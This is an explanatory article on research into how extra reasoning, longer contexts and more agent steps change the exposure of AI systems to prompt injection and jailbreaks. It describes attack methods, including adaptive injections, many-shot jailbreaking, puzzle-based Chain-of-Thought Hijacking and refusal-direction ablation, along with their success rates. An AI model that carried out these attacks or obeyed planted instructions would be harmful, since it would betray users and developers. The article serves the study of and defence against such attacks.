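# How longer reasoning, longer contexts and more agent steps open AI systems to attack

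## How can extra thinking give an attacker more to work with?

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it one token at a time. Since 2024, developers have improved these models partly by letting them reason at length before answering, read more material and take more actions on each request. Researchers call the computation a model uses while answering its inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train it.

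The additional work usually produces better answers, and it can help a model detect attempts to misuse it. But an attacker may be able to influence or observe each extra stretch of reasoning, document or action. Longer deliberation therefore tends to enlarge the system's attack surface, which is the security term for all the points where an attacker can influence a system or learn from it.

### Reasoning, reading and acting

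A reasoning model works in two stages, described in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). First the model writes a reasoning chain, in which each new token depends on the input and the reasoning so far. Then it writes the answer, which depends on the input and the finished chain. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that the chain is ordinary text, which the model writes into a scratchpad and software separates from the reply. The answer's dependence on the chain matters for security because anything that changes the chain can change the answer.

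According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request. API users pay for these tokens but do not see them. Developers choose how hard the model thinks with an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "max". GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none", so developers cannot switch its reasoning off. Researchers who work with open models can control the length more bluntly. Wu and colleagues used budget forcing, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reaches its budget, the software inserts a marker that ends it and prompts for a final answer. If the model tries to stop early, the software adds the word "Wait" and the reasoning continues. A cruder experiment runs the same model with thinking on and off.

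A model's chain of thought has to fit into its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. So does everything else it processes, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, uploaded documents and web search results. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. It holds a million tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models, and 200,000 on older ones. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so a model that can hold a million tokens may not use them all equally well.

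An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model either replies to the user or asks for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model asked for a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

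The loop runs until the model replies instead of making another tool call. In each round, or agent step, the model reads a result and chooses its next action, and a single request can lead to hundreds of steps. Much of the agent's output consists of changes to files on the user's machine rather than text for the user. The prompt grows with each step because it contains the whole of the previous prompt. A web page that the agent opened at step 3 is therefore still part of the input at step 30, unless the software has condensed the history in between, as Codex does once the token count passes a threshold.

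Deliberation can grow through more reasoning tokens, more context or more agent steps. Each can grow without the others. A model can write 20,000 tokens of reasoning about a one-line question or read a 500-page contract with thinking off, and an agent can take 200 steps with hardly any reasoning at each. In ordinary use they rise together, because every step adds a tool result to the context and often more reasoning too. Recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI also keep reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, so the model reads it again on later turns.

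When a model reasons for longer, an attacker has more opportunity to steer the reasoning, prolong it or, where it is visible, read it. A longer context has more room for text that the attacker wrote. With more steps, an agent encounters more outside material and takes more actions that could go wrong.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Some attackers are users who type to the model directly and want something its developer has trained it to refuse. An input that gets the model to provide it is called a jailbreak. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character with no rules, then have the character explain how to make a weapon.

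Other attackers hide instructions in material they control and the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker never talks to the model. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve the candidate. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this *indirect* prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They use "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user overrides the application designer's instructions. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party.

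Hidden instructions work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page as tokens in the same sequence. Developers train models to give some of that text more authority than the rest, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such methods add a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that does not inherently have one.

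Attackers of either sort pursue one of four goals, which correspond to the four categories that Vassilev and colleagues use for attacks on generative AI:

- **Harmful output**, which they call misuse. This is mostly the jailbreaking user's goal.
- **A hijacked action**, or violation of integrity. An agent performs the attacker's task instead of the user's, or alongside it.
- **A leaked secret**, or compromise of privacy. An email assistant forwards private messages to the attacker's inbox, or a chatbot reveals a password from its system prompt.
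- **Wasted compute**, which falls under availability. A short planted instruction sends the model off on a time-consuming task before it gets to the user's question.

The last three are typical of third parties, whose victim is often the user, though a user may well be the one trying to extract the developer's secrets.

Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If 30 out of 200 malicious web pages make an agent send an email the attacker wanted, the rate is 15% of scenarios. The unit matters because an attacker who can try fifty times in a scenario is much more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt.

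It also matters whether the attack can change. A static attack stays the same however the model responds, like a hidden sentence that a tester replays against every model. An adaptive attacker sees how the target or its defences respond and revises the attack, for example by rewording an instruction that the model has just ignored. The attacker does not need access to the model's inner workings to do this. The adaptive procedures in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) edit the injection using only the results of attacking the defended system.

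Injections can succeed far more often when the attacker can retry and adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts at each task and adapt along the way, the success rates were between 30.66% and 95.41%.

The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature, and an attacker can fit one without fitting the other. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that machine-learning papers often use it for an attacker who knows what the defence is, while security researchers use it for one who refines the attack through repeated interaction with the target.

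### How small chances add up

Suppose that a model passes through n points at which an attack could succeed, and that at each of them the chance of failure is p. The chance of getting through one point safely is 1 − p. If the points are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1%, one failure in a thousand, the total risk is about 1% over 10 points, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Larger and smaller values of p follow the same pattern:

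| Chance of failure at each point | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When n × p is small, the total risk is roughly equal to it. As n × p approaches 1, the total risk grows more slowly, reaching about 63% when n × p = 1.

Wu and colleagues apply this argument to reasoning chains that an attacker can read. If the model must keep a key secret, the attacker needs it to appear only once anywhere in the chain, so every further token is another chance to leak it. They give a lower bound on this risk. If the chance of a leak at each token, given everything written before it, is always at least p, then the chance of a leak within L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. This holds even if leaks at different tokens are not independent.

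The plain formula makes two assumptions, and real systems can break both. One is that p stays constant. It may fall, for instance if the model recognises the attack early and is more cautious from then on. If p halved at every point, the total risk would never exceed twice the initial p, however long the process ran. But p may also rise, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure.

The other assumption is independence. Imagine an agent that meets the same planted sentence a hundred times and reacts in the same way every time. Either it falls for the sentence at once or it never does, and the total risk is just p. In general, if each point has the same chance p of failure and nothing is known about how the points are related, the total lies somewhere between p and n × p. For 100 points at 0.1% that means between 0.1% and 10%. The independent figure of 9.5% is close to the top of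 the range, so for small risks the formula is nearer to a worst case than to an average one. (How far measured attacks depart from it is a separate matter.)

What counts as a point depends on the attacker's goal. For an attacker seeking a secret in a visible chain, each token counts. An attacker who wants a particular final answer and cannot see the chain isn't helped by a stray thought that the model corrects before replying, so a chain of 10,000 tokens does not by itself give 10,000 chances. For an agent, the natural unit is the step at which it reads untrusted material or takes an action with consequences. Using one n for all these cases would make long reasoning look far more dangerous than it is.

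Deliberation may also lower p, although the formula so far treats it only as exposure. A model with room to reason can compare a suspicious instruction with the user's request, or look up the rule that applies, before it acts. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues report in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that in many of their tests, with important exceptions, attack success fell towards zero as OpenAI's o1 models reasoned longer.

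The two effects work in opposite directions. In the formula, when n doubles, p must roughly halve for the total risk to stay the same. An agent with a 0.1% risk per step has a total risk of 9.5% over 100 steps and about 18% over 200. For the total over 200 steps to return to 9.5%, the risk per step would have to fall to about 0.05%. Ten times as many steps would require a tenfold reduction.

Extra reasoning at each step of a fixed task might well reduce the overall risk, since the number of steps stays the same and only p, the risk at each point of attack, has to fall. More steps or a longer context directly increase n, the number of such points, and it is less clear that they lower p at all. Only experiments can settle whether deliberation lowers p faster than it raises n, and the result may differ between a user seeking forbidden text and a stranger who has planted a sentence on a web page.

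## When does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Many attacks succeed because a model fails to detect something it could have worked out, such as a forbidden request disguised in a simple code. Reasoning before answering gives the model a chance to detect it.

OpenAI turned this idea into a training method for o1 and the models that followed it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

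1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt and collect its answers, along with reasoning that refers to the rules.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the rules scores the answers.

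Earlier methods used written rules only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to infer the rules from the labeled examples. A developer could instead include the rules in every prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that a comprehensive policy takes up a lot of context.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a letter-substitution cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning chain, recognises the trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law and refuses. On a benchmark of known jailbreaks, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 was also trained differently from those models, so the comparison can't show how much its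 longer thinking contributed.

### Giving o1 more time to think

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, changing only how much reasoning the models did. For most attacks, they also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack or the number of attempts. For each task, they could then plot the attacker's resources against the model's reasoning compute and see whether the attack succeeded at each combination.

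The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, meaning they were not trained on examples of the attacks. Adversarial training is expensive, requires developers to guess which attacks are coming, and often makes a model worse at ordinary work. Extra reasoning usually improves a model's ordinary work, and developers can add it without knowing anything about the attack.

Most of the experiments used arithmetic. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and then asked it to add or multiply two-digit numbers, or to solve a harder problem from a mathematics benchmark. The attacker could write almost anything between the tags, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The setup is unrealistic, but the rule is clear and it is easy to check whether the attack succeeded.

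The simplest attack was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the untrusted span with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack more successful, but for an attack of any given length, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one case, the span contained 22 worked examples that all ended in 42. The model's chain of thought considered doing the same, then went back to the instruction to ignore the tagged text and multiplied 66 by 53 correctly.

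Many-shot jailbreaking is a static attack, so the researchers also tried an adaptive one. A smaller reasoning model wrote the text between the tags, received a description of how the target had responded, and tried again, up to 25 times. Some attempts imitated system errors, and others tried to redefine the word "ignore". On the arithmetic tasks, more reasoning by the target again reduced the attack's success.

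A third attack used soft tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and in this attack the attacker chose the numbers directly, using the model's internals to find values that produced the wrong answer. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so the test gives a rough idea of how much damage a very powerful attacker could do. With enough unrestricted soft tokens, the attack nearly always worked. More thinking still helped the model resist on almost all tasks, but it helped least when the mathematics was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Sound reasoning did not always lead to the right answer. In one successful attack, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 259 and reasoned that it should ignore the tagged text, but then answered 42.

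The researchers also planted instructions in web pages. They gave the model a factual question and a page containing both the answer and injected text that told it to output "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, attack success fell to zero in most settings. In a more realistic version, they gave the model a series of browsing results with the injection in the last one. Repeating the injection up to 256 times did not make the attack much more successful, although the formula for independent chances would predict a much larger increase.

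### Human attackers

In the test closest to real misuse, 40 people tried to make o1-preview produce erotic or extremist content, or help with self-harm or illegal activity. They worked at five levels of reasoning compute, without knowing which level they were attacking, until they had 20 successful prompts for each. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, so they tested each level with 80 prompts that had worked at another.

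| | Level 1 (least compute) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Almost all of the increase came at the two ends of the scale, with little change between levels 2 and 4. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, that chance would have fallen from about 9% at the lowest level to 4.4% at the highest. This is a real gain, but an attacker could offset it by making twice as many attempts, and the attackers got their 20 prompts at every level.

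The transfer results are harder to interpret. With 80 prompts per level, the differences between 21%, 20% and 19% could easily be due to chance. The levels were also tested on different sets of prompts. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked against a model with more reasoning time, and the highest only on prompts that had worked against a model with less. This could explain some of the fall from 36% to 19%.

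### When the rules are ambiguous

Extra reasoning did little to protect the target model when the attacking model targeted real safety policies instead of arithmetic. The researchers gave the attacking model a list of forbidden requests and let it rephrase them in any way that kept the answer relevant to the original request. It succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how much compute the target model used for reasoning.

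It usually removed any sign of bad intent and asked for information that also has legitimate uses. The policy often permits an answer to the new question, so a model that thinks carefully about the policy will give one. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between o1's policies and the automatic grader, which judged each answer against the original harmful request and so applied stricter rules than the ones o1 had followed.

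The same problem appeared when the researchers rephrased forbidden requests in the past tense. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% of the time on the past-tense versions, and more reasoning did not seem to help. But the researchers read the answers and found that many were not clear violations. For example, when asked how people used to plagiarise without getting caught, the model described some familiar kinds of plagiarism, and the grader counted this as a successful attack. Even human evaluators often disagreed about such cases.

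This explanation is plausible and offers some reassurance about the model, but someone could still get dangerous information from answers the policy allows. If a series of innocent questions yields that information, applying the policy more carefully will not help, and the developer has to change the policy or add other protections.

Extra reasoning did help against jailbreaks that stayed the same. The researchers combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers, and scored the models on the worst tenth of their responses to each request. This simulates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. The scores improved almost steadily as the models used more compute.

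### When a little thinking helps the attacker

In some of the arithmetic tests, the attack success rate first rose and then fell as the model used more compute. The attacker's goal was to make the model answer with seven times the correct result, which requires solving the problem, inferring the pattern from the attacker's examples and then multiplying. With very little compute, the model could not do this, so the attack failed. With somewhat more, it could follow the pattern. With even more, it recognised that it should not do so.

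An attack may fail at low compute because the model is too weak to carry it out. The same may apply to agents, since an injected instruction might require several correct tool calls. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes exploit thinking time by making the model think too little or unproductively.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to behave safely under attack:

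1. It can separate its input into parts, and so distinguish instructions from data and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. There are safety rules that set out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules, either from its prompt or from training.
4. It can apply them to the case in front of it, including strange cases that an attacker has designed.

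Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the fourth condition, but they do not consider even that problem solved. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time but still needs someone else to write the law.

Developers can work on the other conditions through training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from different sources, such as the system prompt, the user and a tool result. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so its average failure rate fell by more than half. The model also reached the top of OpenAI's internal test for prompt injection in agents, although that test uses static attacks.

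### Replication on open models

Zaremba and colleagues gave few details of how they controlled the length of o1's reasoning. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues repeated the main idea on 12 open models using budget forcing, a method anyone can reproduce. Budget forcing either cuts the reasoning off at a chosen number of tokens or adds "Wait" to keep it going. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents it as a way to improve performance on difficult reasoning problems.

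A budget of 100 tokens often cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning. Results at the low end of the scale therefore show how a model behaves when interrupted, which may be worse than how it behaves when its reasoning is short but complete.

Wu and colleagues tested prompt injection with 500 prompts in which an unrelated question followed the material the model was supposed to work on. In one, the model had to interpret a law on accounting fraud, and the text ended by asking what books are made of. The injection succeeded if the model answered "paper". Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these questions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000.

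They also tested whether users could extract a secret passcode from the system prompt, which Zaremba and colleagues had not tested. Across 570 attacks, QwQ-32B kept the secret in about 60% of cases at the smallest reasoning budget and 80% at the largest. Both sets of figures count only what appears in the final answer, and the results change when the attacker can read the reasoning chain.

Longer reasoning barely changed how many of 450 directly harmful requests the models refused. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are ambiguous, as Zaremba and colleagues had argued. But the prompts in the injection and extraction tests also contained an explicit rule, such as not to follow any instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues credit that rule for much of the improvement there. The harmful requests came with no such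 rule, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Longer reasoning may therefore have made little difference because the rules were unclear, or because the models had never learned them well enough to reason about them.

The replication supports the claim that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it has been given. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the injected questions contained no persuasion or deception. Even so, QwQ-32B still answered about a quarter of them after 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

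### When the model cannot read the input properly

To apply a rule, a model must also understand what it is looking at. Attackers can change an image's pixels so slightly that a person barely notices, yet a model mistakes the object for something else. Zaremba and colleagues tested such images on a version of o1 with vision and reported that more reasoning improved its accuracy. But the improvement was small. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest compute shown.

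Researchers have proposed that extra compute protects a model more when the attacked input resembles something from its training. To test this, they compared three related vision models, one with no adversarial training, one with a little and one with a lot. The prompt asked about an object in an image and told the model to trust a written description over the image if they conflicted. The researchers repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of adding compute. They then altered the image step by step until the model gave the attacker's answer.

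The repetitions raised the average number of steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the most adversarial training. About two thirds of the larger increase came from giving the description once, and repeating a sentence in the prompt is not much like reasoning.

A second experiment, on a model that does reason, is more convincing. McDonald and colleagues used budget forcing to make InternVL 3.5 think for up to thousands of tokens about each manipulated image. Longer reasoning brought little benefit until they retrained the part of the model that processes images to withstand such attacks, after which it produced significant gains. If the same holds for text, reasoning builds on the robustness a model already has and is a poor substitute for it. Most of their models were small, though, and all the attacks used images.

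### Tests of newer models

The o1 models date from 2024, and those in Wu and colleagues' replication date from 2025. Later work has found smaller and less consistent benefits from reasoning.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held up significantly better than models without reasoning training, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or from giving in to social pressure. Like OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, this study compares different models, so other differences in training may explain part of the advantage.

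For a direct test of thinking time on a recent model, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers trained an attacking model to write prompt injections and then used it, unchanged, against the same target at three levels of reasoning effort. On a benchmark of agent tasks called AgentDyn, the attacker's success rates were as follows:

| Reasoning effort | One try | Ten tries |
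|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

As in the o1 results, more reasoning made attacks succeed less often, but going from low to high effort prevented only about one in ten of the successful attacks. On tasks involving GitHub, a code-sharing site, single-try attacks succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low. The reduction was larger on the Slack tasks of another benchmark, AgentDojo, where single-try success fell from 63.1% to 51.4%. With ten tries, the attacker still succeeded 91.4% of the time at high effort.

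Longer reasoning doesn't seem to affect some attacks. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports two jailbreaks that succeeded more than 85% of the time against OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. One of them works by hijacking the model's reasoning.

Thinking did not help models spot attacks on other systems either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models as detectors, with thinking on and off. Every model had a higher F1 score with thinking off. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detectors had explicit instructions, so this result counts against the view that reasoning helps whenever the rule is clear. But thinking was limited to a budget of 1,024 tokens or the low effort setting, so longer reasoning might have done better.

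Turning thinking on can make an agent more likely to obey an injection. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed agent tasks up to the point where the model first read an injection, then let it continue many times with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the injection from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small Nvidia model, but lowered it from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B.

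Jia and colleagues do not establish why the models differ. Nemotron may have jumped because it is another model that needs to think before it can carry out the attacker's instructions at all. That would not easily explain Gemini's result, since Gemini already obeyed most injections without thinking. All the tests also started from situations that Qwen3-8B had reached with thinking off, so the other models were continuing another model's work.

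The replays do show that the reasoning affects the decision. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B nearly always reacted to a given situation the same way, and differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variation in outcomes. With thinking on, those differences accounted for 62%, and the rest depended on how the reasoning happened to go. When the researchers restarted the model partway through a chain of reasoning, what it had already written influenced whether it obeyed.

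Thinking also helped more against some kinds of injection than others. On banking tasks, it reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance from 60% to 38% when the injection posed as a message from the user, but only from 36% to 29% when the injection openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. The model reasoned for about as long in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that a fake user message makes the model weigh two apparently legitimate requests, while an open override gives it little to reason about.

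## Can long, harmless reasoning wear down a refusal?

In most of the tests so far, the model spent its extra reasoning on the material it had to judge, but an attacker can also try to fill that reasoning with unrelated material. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak that gives the model a hard but harmless puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a logic grid, with a harmful request at the end. The model reasons about the puzzle at length, often for more than five minutes, before it gets to the harmful request, and by then it usually complies.

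The idea came from a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model. The researchers gave it 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. It complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer than usual.

In the full attack, a second model writes the puzzles. After each attempt, software checks whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, and the second model revises the puzzle to make the target reason longer and refuse less. Zhao and colleagues compared this attack with three earlier jailbreaks designed to target reasoning models, again on 100 HarmBench requests. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

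| Target | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded on every request against four other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhao and colleagues ran the earlier attacks themselves, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the targets, to judge the answers. But Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) got much the same result in *Capability-Routed Guard*, where they reran the attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and it succeeded on 100% of requests.

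These target models date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that two other kinds of jailbreak succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the later Fable 5.1. These rates are per attempt and come from different attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the 94% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But the higher rate on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 suggests that newer releases aren't always more robust.

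### The refusal direction

Zhao and colleagues explain the attack in terms of a signal inside the model. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found that, in ordinary chat models, the activations for requests the model refuses differ from those for requests it answers mainly along one direction.

To find this direction, researchers take a set of harmful requests that the model refuses and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations for each request at the same layer and token position, then average each set. If μ is the average for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, then

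refusal direction r = μ − ν.

They then rescale r to length 1, which gives v. The refusal component of any activation h is its projection onto v:

refusal component R = h · v,

which means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ = (4, 1) and ν = (1, 1). Then r = (3, 0) and v = (1, 0), so an activation of (2, 5) has a refusal component of 2. The second number makes no difference because the two averages agree on it.

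Refusal in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, depends heavily on the direction. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the activations, compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%, and when they added it while the model handled harmless requests, compliance fell from 94% to 1%.

The reasoning chain can carry part of the refusal too. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that a small DeepSeek reasoning model always refused. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain:

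| Activations | Reasoning chain | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | Original chain | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | No chain | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | New chain, written under the push | 94% |
| Left alone | The same new chain | 48% |

The original chain protected the model, since compliance was much higher without it. The chain written under the push made the model more likely to comply, and about half of that effect remained after the push ended. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains tended to stress ethical reasons, though they did not check this systematically. A chain about a Sudoku would contain no such reasons, so it might not support a refusal, however long it was.

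### How the signal might fade

Zhao and colleagues propose a mechanism they call refusal dilution, in which the harmful request has less influence on the model's activations as harmless reasoning piles up, and the refusal component shrinks.

The argument rests on attention, the process by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives each earlier token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

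weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens).

Attention weights always add up to 1. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that every token of reasoning adds a term to the denominator of each weight, which leaves less weight for the original input. If all tokens had the same score, a 50-token request followed by 1,000 tokens of reasoning would receive 4.8% of the attention. After 47,000 tokens, it would receive 0.1%. Real models score tokens very unevenly and can give an important request a much higher score than the text around it, so a model could in principle resist this tendency.

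Zhao and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-14B write a 47,000-token chain of reasoning about a puzzle. They cut text from the middle to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens, keeping the puzzle and the request the same. The refusal component fell as the chain grew when the request was harmful, most strongly in the later layers, but barely changed when the request was harmless. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a weaker form of this pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

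This is a much cleaner test of length than the pilot, because the prompt stays fixed. But the researchers measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had turned to the harmful request, and the signal might recover once it does. They also measured only the signal at each length, so the experiment does not show how often the model would have complied.

They then compared the attention on the harmful request with the attention on the puzzle text in the same prompt. The ratio fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000. This suggests that attention moves away from the harmful request in particular, because the ratio would stay the same if both parts lost attention in proportion. The fall is modest, however, and the measurements stop at 4,000 tokens.

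Attention heads are the units within each layer that assign these weights. Zhao and colleagues identified 60 heads whose attention to the harmful request declined most clearly as the chain grew. Switching off six of them lowered the refusal component more than switching off six random heads. This links the shift in attention to the weaker signal, though they again measured the signal rather than the model's answer.

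*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that switching off up to 20 safety-related attention heads reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals tested in each of three chat models. But using a few adversarial tokens to draw attention away from the safety-relevant text made attacks succeed on 36% of requests for Mistral and 30% for LLaMA-3. Apparently, the rest of the model can compensate more easily for a missing head than for one whose attention has been diverted. A long puzzle could therefore weaken refusals by diverting attention, even if removing the same heads would have little effect.

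*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning about a harmful request, then lose it abruptly just before they answer. In better-aligned models, the signal drops little or not at all, and may even rise towards the end. Long reasoning evidently does not always weaken the signal when it stays on the subject of the request.

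Attacks that don't rely on long reasoning can also weaken the refusal component. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), eight ordinary jailbreak templates, such as one that tells the model it is in developer mode, all lowered it. So a falling component may show that an attack is working without showing that length is the reason.

### Length, disguise or search?

In the s1-32B pilot, the researchers changed the prompt to get the longest reasoning chains. A prompt that urges a model to work through a request step by step may encourage it to help with the request as well as to reason for longer.

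In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) lengthened the reasoning of four open models without changing the prompt, by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning. Across 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, reasoning past the point where the models would have stopped made little difference to compliance. Up to that point, more reasoning tended to make the models comply more, except for gpt-oss-20b, which complied less. The pilot's rise from 27% to 51% is therefore similar to what happened in other models, but its rise from 51% to 80% may be due in good part to the changed prompt.

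The full attack also disguises the harmful request as part of the puzzle and revises the puzzle after seeing how the target responds. Either step could raise the success rate even if length had no effect. A similar search in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), which used feedback to evolve prompts that imitate reasoning, reached success rates of 88% to 96% on five models and 54% on GPT-5.

To isolate the effect of reasoning length, researchers would need to keep the final puzzles fixed, vary only how long the model reasons about them, and measure how often it complies. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this when they ran the attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests at three reasoning-effort settings. It succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high.

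The attack's success rate did not rise with reasoning effort, so the result doesn't support a simple rule that more effort makes a model easier to jailbreak. But with 50 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Effort is also an imperfect measure of reasoning length. Zhao and colleagues note that it's unclear how directly the setting controls length, and a hard puzzle might lead to long reasoning even at a low setting. High effort wasn't a reliable defense either, since the attack still worked on two thirds of requests at that setting.

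### What the reasoning is about

In the budget-forcing replication by Wu, Xiang and colleagues, open models refused plainly harmful requests about equally often however long they reasoned. Ri and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They used the activations at the first token of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, and their predictor scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. If the model has in effect decided that early, further reasoning is unlikely to change the decision.

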